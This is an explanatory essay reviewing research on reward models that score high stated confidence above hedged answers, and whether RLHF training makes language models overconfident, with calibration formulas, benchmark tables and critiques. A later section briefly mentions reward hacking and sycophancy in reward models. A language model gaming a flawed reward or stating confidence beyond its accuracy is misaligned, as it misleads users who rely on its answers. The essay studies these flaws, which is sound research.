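# Reward models that favor stated confidence, and overconfidence in language models trained with RLHF

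## Stated confidence, how it is measured, and the claim about reward models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will rate their confidence in an answer when asked. The rating is useful only if it tracks how often the model is right, and in many tests it is too high. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attributed part of this overconfidence to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce answers people like, and specifically to the reward model, the network that scores the answers during that training.

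In the opening example, a language model answers a question wrongly but rates its confidence high. An ordinary reward model scores this wrong answer higher with a high confidence rating attached than with a low one. If training pushes a language model towards whatever scores well, it should push the model towards high confidence ratings, even when they aren't justified.

### The training pipeline

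RLHF begins with a pretrained model, which has learned only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Developers then train it on example answers written by people. This step is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the resulting model is called the SFT model.

Next, people compare answers. For a prompt x they look at two responses and pick the better one, which gives a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r. A rejected response has lost a comparison and may still be perfectly true. To build the reward model, developers usually take the SFT model, remove the last layer (the one that outputs token probabilities) and put in a layer that outputs a single number, R(x, y). They then train it to minimize

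L = −E[log σ(R(x, y_c) − R(x, y_r))]

Here E is the average over all comparisons, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. One can read σ of the score difference as the probability that the chosen response wins the comparison. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If the chosen response scores two points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13.

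The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score does not change the result, as *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, notes. A score therefore has no fixed meaning such as "true", and correctness affects scores only as far as the people comparing answers noticed it and cared about it. Leng and colleagues point out that the usual comparison datasets lack both prompts that ask for a confidence rating and responses that contain one, such as "Confidence: 9". A reward model therefore has to extrapolate from other text when it scores a response with such a rating.

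In the last step the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm named Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Since the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for people, enough pressure of this kind turns up answers that score well without being good. Developers therefore add a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model. In *OpenRLHF* (2024), which describes the software that Leng and colleagues used, the penalty applies at every token. Writing π for the model in training, the quantity to maximize is the average of

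R(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution has a known form: π(y|x) is proportional to π_SFT(y|x) · e^(R(x,y)/β). Take one answer with two possible endings, "Confidence: 10" and "Confidence: 5", and suppose the first scores higher by d. At the optimum, the odds of the first ending against the second are e^(d/β) times what they were in the SFT model. With β at 0.05, the starting value for one of the two models that Leng and colleagues trained, a gap of only 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 7. Real training runs stop well short of the optimum. Still, the answer is the same under both endings, so nothing except the penalty pulls the other way, and a small but steady preference could matter a good deal.

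*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains the language model directly on the chosen and rejected responses, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The trained model π is also an implicit reward model, because β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] scores any answer y to a prompt x, where π_ref is the model before DPO.

### Stated confidence and token probabilities

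The word "confidence" can refer to two things that are easy to confuse. The first is based on the probability that a language model computes for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question with lettered options, the probability of the token "B" is a measure of the model's confidence in B, and anyone with access to the token probabilities can read it directly. The second is stated confidence, which the model expresses in its text with a phrase such as "highly likely" or a number. It is often the only kind available to users of closed commercial models.

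Leng and colleagues obtain stated confidence with a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's question. In this confidence prompt, they ask the model to give its best response first and then rate, from 0 to 10, its confidence in the response's "accuracy or helpfulness". That wording is a bit loose, because a 7 for helpfulness is not a 70% chance of being right. In the prompts for testing the trained models, however, they also ask how certain the model is that its answer is correct.

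Neither quantity is calculated from the other. A model can assign a probability of 0.6 to "B" and then write "Confidence: 9". Correcting one may also leave the other unchanged. Raising the temperature, which flattens the token probabilities, is a standard fix for overconfident probabilities. But *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that even at maximum temperature, models still produced phrases that signal certainty more readily than hedges.

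### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), for which zero is a perfect score. Answers are grouped into bins by confidence, and ECE is the average absolute gap between each bin's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by the bin's share of the answers.

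AUC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which ECE does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means that confidence separates them no better than chance.

Suppose a model rates every answer 10 out of 10 and is right 60% of the time. All its answers fall into one bin, with confidence 1.0 and accuracy 0.60, so its ECE is 0.40. Every right answer ties with every wrong one, so its AUC is 0.5. If its accuracy rises to 75% and it still rates every answer 10, its ECE falls to 0.25 but its AUC stays at 0.5. Calibration as measured by ECE has improved a lot, but the ratings still don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This matters here because RLHF can change accuracy and stated confidence at the same time.

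A good calibration score can also be misleading. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) points out that a system that guesses at random between two options and always reports 50% confidence has a perfect ECE.

Some later work instead uses the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between stated confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets its best expected score by reporting its true chance of being right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, July 2026) applied it to the stated confidence of 15 frontier models on 200 private questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than a calibrated random guesser.

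Papers tend to print accuracy and ECE but leave out average stated confidence, which is the number one would most like to have when the claim is that training raised it. A bound recovers much of it. Let bin b hold a share w_b of the answers, with accuracy a_b and average confidence c_b. Overall accuracy is A = Σ w_b a_b and average confidence is C = Σ w_b c_b. Then

C − A = Σ w_b (c_b − a_b) ≤ Σ w_b |c_b − a_b| = ECE

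so C is at most A + ECE. The two are equal when no bin is underconfident, that is, when c_b is at least a_b everywhere. Where some bins are underconfident, the sum overshoots. Say half the answers carry confidence 0.9 and are right 70% of the time, while the other half carry 0.5 and are right 60% of the time. Accuracy is 0.65 and ECE is 0.15, which gives a bound of 0.80, against a true average of 0.70.

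The bound is tight for models that are overconfident nearly everywhere. Leng and colleagues report a control run with an accuracy of 0.503, an ECE of 0.497 and an AUC of 0.5 on an object-counting test. The accuracy and ECE add up to exactly 1, as they would if the model rated every answer 10. Stated ratings also cluster in milder cases. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models without calibration training use only a few points of the scale.

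### What was known by 2023

The first evidence that RLHF harms calibration concerned token probabilities. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied Anthropic's language models of up to 52 billion parameters and found that the large pretrained ones were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. In a side experiment, versions of the models trained with RLHF appeared very miscalibrated. This did not surprise the researchers, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward. Setting the temperature to 2.5, which with two options turns a probability of 0.95 into about 0.76, largely corrected the miscalibration on three different tests. The same temperature worked on all three, which suggests that RLHF had mostly made the probabilities too extreme without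 removing the information in them.

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On a subset of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, GPT-4 had an ECE of 0.007 after pretraining and 0.074 after post-training with PPO. These figures were also computed from token probabilities, in this case the probabilities of the options A to D.

Tian and colleagues then tested whether stated confidence did better. They gave five models trained with RLHF 1,000 questions from TriviaQA (trivia), 1,000 from SciQ (school science), and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. They could not see most of the models' token probabilities, so they estimated them by asking each question ten times and counting how often the most common answer came up. To get stated confidence, they asked each model for a guess and a probability. The table gives the ECE of the sampled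 probabilities, then of the stated confidence when the prompt asked for a single guess.

| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140 → 0.068 | 0.256 → 0.234 | 0.451 → 0.389 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 → 0.024 | 0.219 → 0.201 | 0.445 → 0.350 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 → 0.049 | 0.216 → 0.265 | 0.432 → 0.440 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 → 0.072 | 0.181 → 0.204 | 0.409 → 0.345 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 → 0.071 | 0.266 → 0.196 | 0.405 → 0.386 |

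Stated confidence does better in 12 of the 15 cells, though often only slightly. Asking for several guesses, with a probability for each, produced larger gains. With four guesses, GPT-4 got down to 0.056 on SciQ and 0.198 on TruthfulQA. Llama's results are more mixed than its row shows. Its stated confidence did worse on TriviaQA, at 0.793 against 0.865, on a measure of how well confidence picks out the questions worth answering. Tian and colleagues call this measure AUC, but it differs from the AUC defined above.

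Later comparisons have not settled which kind of confidence is better. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists studies that disagree and finds that the result can depend on the measurement method, even for the same answers. The finding of harm to token probabilities has held up better. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three models from one lineage and finds the pretrained and SFT versions better calibrated than the DPO version, which is significantly miscalibrated. The comparison also suggests a cause unrelated to a preference for confident ratings, which is that the DPO loss, unlike the losses used in pretraining and SFT, is not a proper scoring rule. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) suggests the chat format as another possible cause, since earlier tests of instruction-tuned models had always used it.

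None of the 2022 and 2023 results shows what RLHF does to stated confidence. Kadavath and colleagues and OpenAI compared models before and after RLHF, but they measured token probabilities. Tian and colleagues measured stated confidence, but only in models that had already been through RLHF. An ECE of 0.35 on TruthfulQA is bad, but it might have been just as bad before RLHF.

### The argument

Leng and colleagues set out to fill that gap and to explain what they found there. Their case comes down to two premises and a proposed cure:

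1. Reward models prefer high stated confidence, in the sense of scoring it higher, regardless of the quality of the answer.
2. Training a language model against such a reward model raises its stated confidence beyond its accuracy.

So correcting the reward, either by retraining the reward model or by recalculating its scores, should restore calibration.

The word "regardless" matters in the first premise because a reward model that scored high confidence ratings up on good answers and down on bad ones would be working as intended. The test therefore has to include bad answers. The second premise requires the reward model's preference to affect the trained model, and it isn't obvious how it would. Ordinary RLHF prompts seldom ask for a confidence rating, so the reward model has few ratings to score, and the effect would have to carry over from something else, such as assured prose. Leng and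 colleagues are careful here, writing that the bias "potentially" explains the overconfidence.

Rewarding a model for giving low confidence ratings to poor answers could reduce its stated confidence, whatever had raised it. The method's success would therefore be only weak evidence that overconfidence comes from reward models that favor stated confidence.

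## Whether reward models prefer high stated confidence

Testing whether reward models prefer high stated confidence doesn't require training a model. Leng and colleagues added confidence ratings to existing answers and checked whether the ratings changed the reward models' scores. The answers came from RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts on chat, reasoning and safety, each with a chosen and a rejected response. Researchers normally use it to measure how often a reward model scores the chosen response higher.

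### The RewardBench test

Leng and colleagues put the confidence prompt before each question and added a line such as "Confidence: 8" to the end of each response. They drew the number at random, from 7 to 10 for a high rating and from 0 to 3 for a low one, so it carries no information about the answer. They then ran four comparisons on each reward model:

- the original pair, without the prompt or any ratings
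- two copies of the chosen response, one rated high and one rated low
- two copies of the rejected response, one rated high and one rated low
- the rejected response rated high against the chosen response rated low

On the original pairs, the reward model ArmoRM-Llama3-8B scored the chosen response higher 2,737 times and the rejected one higher 231 times. Between two copies of the same rejected response, one with a high confidence rating and one with a low rating, it scored the high-confidence copy higher by 2,598 to 374. When the rejected response had the high rating and the chosen response the low one, the rejected response won 1,754 to 1,198. Adding these ratings, which were random numbers at the end of each answer, cut the share of pairs in which the chosen response won from 92% to 41%.

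These counts measure how often the preference appears, but the e^(d/β) formula depends on its size. The last comparison gives a rough idea of that size. On balance, the ratings flipped about half of the pairs, and in those pairs they moved the scores by more than the gap between the two responses.

The other model in the main test, Tulu-2-DPO-7B, is a DPO model used as an implicit reward model, and its preference for high ratings was much weaker. On rejected responses, it favored the high rating over the low one 1,755 to 1,222. The chosen response still won most of the time when it carried the low rating, by 1,922 to 1,063, compared with 2,240 to 745 when there were no ratings.

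The preference for high stated confidence held almost regardless of response quality. ArmoRM favored the high rating on 97% of chosen responses and 87% of rejected ones, so quality made some difference. For Tulu, the figures were 60% and 59%.

### What happens without the confidence prompt

The confidence prompt itself might produce the effect. Leng and colleagues raise this possibility in an appendix, where they tested 15 models, including these two, both with the prompt and with only the ratings. The table gives the results for seven of the 15 on two copies of the same rejected response, with wins for the high rating listed first.

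| Model | With the prompt | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 2,598 to 374 | 1,510 to 1,358 |
| Llama-3-8b-rm-mixture | 2,785 to 177 | 2,539 to 385 |
| internlm2-20b-reward | 2,467 to 516 | 2,220 to 760 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 2,437 to 545 | 1,760 to 1,206 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 1,755 to 1,222 | 1,831 to 1,146 |
| UltraRM-13b | 1,615 to 1,301 | 1,389 to 1,498 |
| stablelm-2-12b-chat | 1,992 to 982 | 1,147 to 1,810 |

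With the prompt, all 15 models favored the high rating on rejected responses, and the median model did so 83% of the time. Without it, 13 still did, but the median fell to 63%. ArmoRM's preference nearly disappeared on rejected responses but remained on chosen ones (1,736 to 1,098), which is closer to how a good reward model should behave. The stablelm model switched to favoring low ratings on both kinds of response.

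Ten of the 15 reward models favored the high-confidence rejected response over the low-confidence chosen one when the prompt was included, but none did without it.

Leng and colleagues included the prompt so that the reward model could interpret the confidence scale. Without it, "Confidence: 3" might mean 3 out of 10 or 3 out of 5, so removing the prompt may hide a preference that was there all along. But the prompt also includes an instruction for the model to give its "best response", and an answer that ends in "Confidence: 1" looks like a poor attempt at that, so the prompt may create part of the preference. The counts can't distinguish between these explanations. A prompt that only explained the scale would have been a useful control.

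Leng and colleagues call the bias "inherent", which is too strong for ArmoRM. The description fits Llama-3-8b-rm-mixture much better, since even without any prompt it favored the high confidence rating in 87% of comparisons on rejected responses. This matters because they later used this reward model to train Llama.

### What the comparisons can prove

Only the comparison on rejected responses can show bias, but some of those responses are fine. The paper's example is an answer to "How do I detail a car?" that covers washing, polishing, waxing and vacuuming. The answer is short and a bit plain, but nothing in it is obviously wrong, so scoring it higher with a stated confidence of 8 than with a 2 is not clearly a mistake.

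Leng and colleagues accounted for this problem when they built training data for their remedy. They excluded math pairs in which both responses reached the same answer, because rewarding low confidence on a correct answer would be misleading. They did not filter the RewardBench test this way. I would still expect some bias to remain after such filtering, because ArmoRM's behavior would be entirely proper only if something like 87% of the rejected responses deserved a high rating, which is hard to believe of a benchmark that includes reasoning problems.

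A second gap, harder to dismiss than the first, is that none of the four comparisons is between a high rating and no rating. The reward model scores high ratings above low ones, but it could be adding points for "Confidence: 9", taking off points for "Confidence: 2", or both. It might even score "Confidence: 9" below the same answer with no rating.

### Liking confidence or disliking hedges

Earlier evidence on this gap concerns confidence expressed in phrases rather than numbers. *Relying on the Unreliable* tested a reward model from the OpenAssistant project, built on a small language model called DeBERTa. Every question had the form "What is the capital of X?", and the responses used 30 common phrasings, some emphatic ("I'm certain it's"), some hedged and some plain. The paper also measured how often people would rely on answers with each phrasing.

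| Phrasing | Average reward | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.03 | 86% |
| Emphatic | 0.82 | 89% |
| Hedged | −1.86 | 10% |

The reward model scored emphatic phrasing 3.2 points below plain phrasing and 2.7 points above hedged phrasing. It therefore penalized comments on certainty of either kind, and hedges most of all. If it simply favored whatever sounds confident, emphatic phrasing should have scored at least as high as plain phrasing.

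The reliance figures come from a user study. In its first part, 25 people saw a hard question about a capital city and only the opening words of an AI system's answer, then chose whether to rely on the system or look the answer up. They relied on plain statements almost exactly as often as on emphatic ones. So a model that drops its hedges sounds confident to users even if it adds no emphasis.

Further groups of 25 played 50 rounds with feedback after each. One group saw five emphatic but wrong answers among the first 20. These participants scored 76% in those rounds and only 86% afterwards, although every later answer was well calibrated. Another group instead saw five hedged but correct answers, and scored 66% early on and 98% afterwards. Overconfidence lowered scores for longer than underconfidence did, at least in a short game.

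A reward model may learn to penalize hedges from the people who compare answers. The same paper searched the comparison datasets behind the DeBERTa model and found hedges in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). In head-to-head comparisons, hedged texts won 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones, so the raters disfavored hedges but did not favor emphasis.

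These differences are small, and they may not reflect a dislike of hedging as such, because hedged answers tend to be worse. When nine chat models answered questions from MMLU, their hedged answers were right 32% of the time and their emphatic ones 53%. A rater who cared only about accuracy would therefore reject hedged answers more often, and a reward model trained on those choices could learn to penalize the hedge itself.

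In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a survey of how language models express uncertainty, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) suggest that confident answers probably look more helpful to raters. They also point to instruction-tuning data as an earlier source of the preference. In three of four such datasets, emphatic phrases outnumbered hedges, although ambiguous phrases were the largest group in most of them. Developers usually build a reward model from an SFT model, so some of the preference could exist before the reward model is trained on any comparisons.

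### Wrong answers and newer reward models

The strongest evidence on hedges comes from *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), which retested the DeBERTa model alongside four newer reward models, including the one at the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. The tests used questions with known answers, from MMLU, grade-school math and two other sets, which avoids the problem of rejected responses that are actually acceptable.

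They start from the ranking that an unbiased reward model should give. Write C for a correct answer, I for an incorrect one, and +U for the same answer with the opening "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The scores should then satisfy

r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I)

Hedging should slightly lower a reward model's score for a correct answer and raise its score for an incorrect one, but it should never make a correct answer score below an incorrect one.

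The reward models favored the direct version of a wrong answer over the hedged one in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was a model from the Allen Institute for AI, which favored the hedged version 62.6% of the time on one dataset. The leaderboard's top model, Skywork-Llama-8B, favored the hedged version of a wrong answer in 2.4% of cases on MMLU and 0.7% on the math questions. When the correct answer was hedged, the models also picked it over a wrong one less often, by 22.6 percentage points on average.

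The penalty has not shrunk as reward models have improved. The old DeBERTa model showed the smallest penalty, 9.4 points, but it performs so poorly overall that its preferences may be close to noise.

Fein and colleagues also tested confidence ratings, using the words "low", "medium" and "high" because some models favor particular numbers. For each correct answer, they found which rating the reward model scored highest, then correlated that rating with whether the model had picked the correct answer. A correlation of 1 would be ideal, but the five models ranged from 0.001 to 0.350, so the rating a model favored was only weakly related to whether it had picked correctly.

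That supports the claim that reward models handle ratings badly, but it isn't a repeat of the RewardBench result. A model that almost always favored "high" and one that chose at random would both score near zero.

There is strong evidence that reward models penalize expressed uncertainty. The penalty appears when only the phrasing changes and the answer stays the same, when the answer is known to be wrong, and in recent models. There is little evidence that reward models add points for confidence, and in the one direct comparison, plain statements scored higher than confident ones. The first premise is sound if it means that answers with high confidence ratings score higher than answers with low ones, at least when the prompt asks for a rating.

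When a model has to give a confidence rating, it hardly matters whether the reward model penalizes low ratings or rewards high ones, because both push the ratings up. The difference matters more when no rating is requested, because a penalty on hedges would then push the model towards plain statements but not towards adding "Confidence: 10".

### Removing the preference, and how it compares with other biases

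Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the bias without retraining. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, its activations h, and computes the score from them. They averaged h over hedged answers, subtracted the average over the same answers without the hedge, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that stands for hedging. They then replaced h with

h − (p·h)p

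which deletes whatever part of h lies along p.

To see why this works on average, suppose the last layer is linear, so that the score is w·h plus a constant. Hedging shifts the average activations by cp, a multiple of p, and so changes the average score by c(w·p). After the deletion, the shift is cp − (p·cp)p = 0, so the average penalty on those examples disappears. The part of the effect that differs from answer to answer remains, and could still carry useful information.

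The results suggest that it does. The table gives figures before and after the deletion.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats direct one, MMLU | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged, in points |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 37.6% → 48.9% | 9.4 → −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 2.9% → 82.9% | 30.6 → −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 6.1% → 69.7% | 23.1 → 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 28.3% → 80.4% | 22.6 → 0.5 |
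| Skywork-Llama-8B | 2.4% → 47.1% | 27.1 → 0.8 |

Before the change, Skywork-Llama-8B favored the direct version of a correct MMLU answer almost every time, whether or not it ranked the unhedged answers correctly. Afterwards, it favored the direct version 65% of the time when it ranked them correctly and 34% of the time when it didn't. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

Deletion worked less consistently for ratings. Deleting the directions for "low", "medium" and "high" doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B, from 0.182 to 0.386, but cut it from 0.350 to 0.129 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Deleting only half of each component left the Llama model's correlation intact. The better models' response to ratings apparently combines a bias with some information about the answer.

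The method also reduces length bias, the best-known flaw of this kind. On math problems, the DeBERTa model picked the correct answer over a wrong one 49.5% of the time when the correct answer was concise and 83.7% when it was padded. Newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the bias, tend to have the opposite bias. The Allen Institute's model's accuracy fell from 81.2% to 56.2% when the correct answer was padded, and deleting the length direction raised it to 75.5%.

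Sycophancy, here meaning a preference for answers that agree with the user, was harder to remove. On questions they could otherwise answer, the reward models still favored a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. Deleting the direction for agreement also reduced agreement with users who were right, or caused other trade-offs. Hedges and padding can be added to any answer, so their directions are largely separate from correctness, whereas agreeing is the correct answer when the user is right.

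All of these could lead to reward hacking, in which training exploits a flawed reward. But a flaw affects training only if the language model's answers vary in the relevant feature. Answers always vary in length, so a length bias can always affect training. Ordinary answers rarely include a confidence rating, but some contain hedges. In ordinary RLHF, a bias against hedges is therefore more likely than a bias about confidence ratings to shape what a model learns, although Fein and colleagues did not train any language models to test this.

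## Whether the preference makes trained models overconfident

To test whether RLHF raises stated confidence, Leng and colleagues first compared publicly available models before and after preference training. They compared a Llama-3-8B SFT model with a version trained further with PPO, and the SFT model Tulu-2-7B with its DPO version, Tulu-2-DPO-7B. Each model answered questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The SFT models spread their ratings over more of the scale, while the PPO and DPO versions gave mostly high ones. Leng and colleagues report the same pattern on five more datasets.

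The comparison comes as histograms, with no average confidence before and after. The Tulu pair also can't show what caused the shift. A DPO model's implicit reward is β log(π/π_ref), so for one answer with two possible ratings, the gap in reward is

β × (log-odds of the high rating after DPO − log-odds of the high rating before DPO)

where the odds are those of the high rating against the low one. If Tulu-2-DPO-7B scores "Confidence: 9" above "Confidence: 2", that just means DPO made the 9 more likely relative to the 2. The preference and the shift in ratings are the same fact measured twice, and one can't explain the other. With PPO the reward model is a separate network, so the question of cause at least makes sense.

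### What ordinary PPO changed

For their main experiment, Leng and colleagues trained two SFT models, one from the Llama-3-8B family and one from the Mistral-7B family, on 20,480 prompts each. They tested the results on six datasets: CommonsenseQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA, GSM8K (grade-school math problems), Object Counting, and four professional exams from MMLU. The models answered the questions in each dataset both directly and after step-by-step reasoning, which makes 12 comparisons per model and 24 in all.

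The paper states that ordinary PPO worsened calibration, with higher ECE and lower AUC than the SFT models. Its results don't support the ECE claim. ECE rose in only 11 of the 24 comparisons (three of 12 for Llama and eight of 12 for Mistral), and six of the eight Mistral increases were smaller than half a percentage point. The AUC claim has slightly more support, since AUC fell in 15 of the 24 comparisons.

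Averaging each model's 12 results shows why ECE is a poor guide here.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SFT | 0.549 | 0.387 | 0.936 |
| Llama, PPO | 0.592 | 0.355 | 0.947 |
| Llama, PPO with confidence prompts | 0.588 | 0.403 | 0.992 |
| Mistral, SFT | 0.585 | 0.369 | 0.954 |
| Mistral, PPO | 0.595 | 0.369 | 0.964 |
| Mistral, PPO with confidence prompts | 0.596 | 0.373 | 0.969 |

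Accuracy plus ECE, the upper bound on average stated confidence derived earlier, was between 0.86 and 1.0 after SFT. It was higher after ordinary PPO in all 24 comparisons, but always by less than 2.5 points. So PPO apparently raised stated confidence, but on Llama accuracy rose by more.

Llama's results on GSM8K with step-by-step reasoning are the clearest case of ECE falling because the model became more accurate, not less confident. PPO raised accuracy from 0.548 to 0.739 and cut ECE from 0.437 to 0.257, while implied confidence went from 0.985 to 0.996. The model rated nearly everything 10 both before and after PPO.

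The bound could understate the increase, because it overshoots when an SFT model is underconfident in some bins. This is plausible on CommonsenseQA, where Llama's accuracy was above 70%, and it may be one reason the histograms appear to show a larger change than the sums. The problem should be much smaller where accuracy is low. On GSM8K with direct answers, the Llama SFT model was right 12% of the time, so almost any rating above 1 was too high and the bound should be nearly exact. The bound rose from 0.983 to 0.994 in that setting.

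Training length may also explain the discrepancy. The name of the public PPO model, Llama-3-8b-rlhf-100k, suggests that its developers used about 100,000 prompts, roughly five times as many as Leng and colleagues did.

The increase appeared in all 24 comparisons, so it is unlikely to be due to which questions happened to be chosen, but the comparisons come from only two ordinary PPO runs. The increase is also small, and most of the overconfidence was there before the reward model played any part in training. Before PPO, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was already about 39 points for the Llama model and 37 for the Mistral model.

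### When the reward model scores the ratings

Ordinary PPO is a weak test of the second premise, because its training prompts did not include the confidence prompt, so the reward model's preference for high ratings could have had only an indirect effect.

PPO with confidence prompts is a better test. Leng and colleagues added the confidence prompt to a quarter of the single-turn training prompts and did not change the reward model. The language model therefore wrote confidence ratings during training, and the reward model scored them together with the answers. Llama's reward model strongly favored high ratings even on rejected responses, so the ratings should rise if the second premise is right.

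Llama became more overconfident after RLHF. If a model rated its confidence 10 out of 10 on every answer, its expected calibration error (ECE) would be exactly one minus its accuracy, so the two would sum to 1. That sum rose from 0.936 in the SFT model to 0.992 after RLHF. On TruthfulQA with direct answers, ECE rose from 0.461 to 0.548 even though accuracy improved slightly, from 0.411 to 0.441. On GSM8K with direct answers, and on Object Counting in both answer styles, the RLHF model's ECE was exactly one minus its accuracy and its AUC was exactly 0.5, as they would be if it rated every answer 10.

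The ratings also became less informative about which answers were correct. On SciQ with direct answers, AUC was 0.607 for the SFT model and 0.651 after ordinary PPO, but 0.505 after PPO with confidence prompts, very close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

Adding the prompts gives the reward model ratings to score, but it also makes the language model write ratings thousands of times during reinforcement learning. Such repetition might narrow any output to its most common value. PPO-M, one of the paper's remedies, is good evidence against this explanation, because it keeps the prompts and changes only the reward model, and the ratings do not rise in the same way.

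The effect was small on Mistral. Accuracy plus ECE rose from 0.954 to 0.969, and most of that increase had already appeared with ordinary PPO. Adding the confidence prompts made almost no difference with step-by-step reasoning.

The training settings may explain this, though Leng and colleagues did not test it. They started Mistral with a drift penalty of 0.05 and Llama with one of 0.01. At the theoretical optimum, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 7 with Mistral's penalty and by about 22,000 with Llama's. Neither run would get near its optimum, but Llama was penalized much less for moving away from the SFT model. Mistral's learning rate was also a fifth of Llama's (1e-7 against 5e-7), so each update moved it less. PPO changed Mistral less in other respects too, raising its average accuracy by one point, compared with four for Llama. The Mistral reward model, which Leng and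 colleagues trained on different comparisons, may also have had a weaker preference for stated confidence.

So the second premise clearly holds for one model, under conditions that ordinary RLHF does not usually create. If developers include requests for confidence ratings in their RLHF prompts, perhaps to improve calibration, an uncorrected reward model is likely to make calibration worse.

### Where the rest of the overconfidence comes from

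Other models also give high confidence ratings, as these two SFT models did before PPO. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when asked for a percentage. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* sampled ten answers per math problem from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 0.5, and the ratings clustered at a few high values even when the answers were wrong.

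That paper describes this as the distribution before reinforcement learning, but that refers only to the reinforcement learning done in the paper. The three models are finished releases, so their developers' post-training may already have shaped the ratings. A weaker form of this objection applies to the SFT models that Leng and colleagues used. Developers often fine-tune on answers written by other chat models, so an SFT model could learn overconfidence from a model trained with RLHF.

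Part of the mechanism behind stated confidence seems to exist before post-training. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models hold fairly accurate information about whether they are right, but in a direction of their activations almost perpendicular to the one that governs stated confidence. Shifting the activations along the second direction changes the confidence a model states, and this works in instruction-tuned models even with directions taken from pretrained ones. A pretrained model therefore already has something like a control for stated confidence that has little connection to its accuracy. The finding doesn't show how much confidence models state before post-training.

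The obvious experiment is to compare confidence ratings from the pretrained, SFT and RLHF versions of one model. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), which traced much of the overconfidence in instruction-tuned models to a small set of internal components, still listed that comparison as a next step. Other papers cite Leng and colleagues for the general claim that RLHF makes stated overconfidence worse, but the ordinary PPO runs can't support a claim that broad.

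#### Training on verifiable answers

Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and gives 1 for right and 0 for wrong. This training doesn't use a reward model trained on human preferences. If overconfidence also grows under it, a preference for confident answers can't be the only cause.

Evidence for this often concerns token probabilities. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, a study from Amazon's AI labs, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models this way and found them extremely overconfident. They measured confidence as the probability of the token that gives the final decision, such as "B" or "Unsafe". But the models were already overconfident before the training. On CommonsenseQA, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 67.5% to 73.7%, while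 its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 29.9 to 24.4 points. The error fell by about as much as accuracy rose, so the model's confidence hardly moved.

Yaldiz and colleagues also explain why the training couldn't fix this. They sampled 64 answers per question from the original models, and in at least 94% of them the decision token had a probability above 0.99. The reasoning has usually reached an option by then, and the last token only repeats it. That explanation is convincing for token probabilities, but it doesn't apply to a rating, which the model writes as a separate judgment after its answer.

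*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) measured how often the Tülu 3 models, built on Llama-3.1-8B, made confident errors at each stage of training. The rate rose after SFT, again after DPO, and again after training on verifiable answers, when it reached 3.83%. That was 13.7 times the pretrained model's rate and 37% above the rate after DPO. The paper's measures of sharpening also come from token probabilities.

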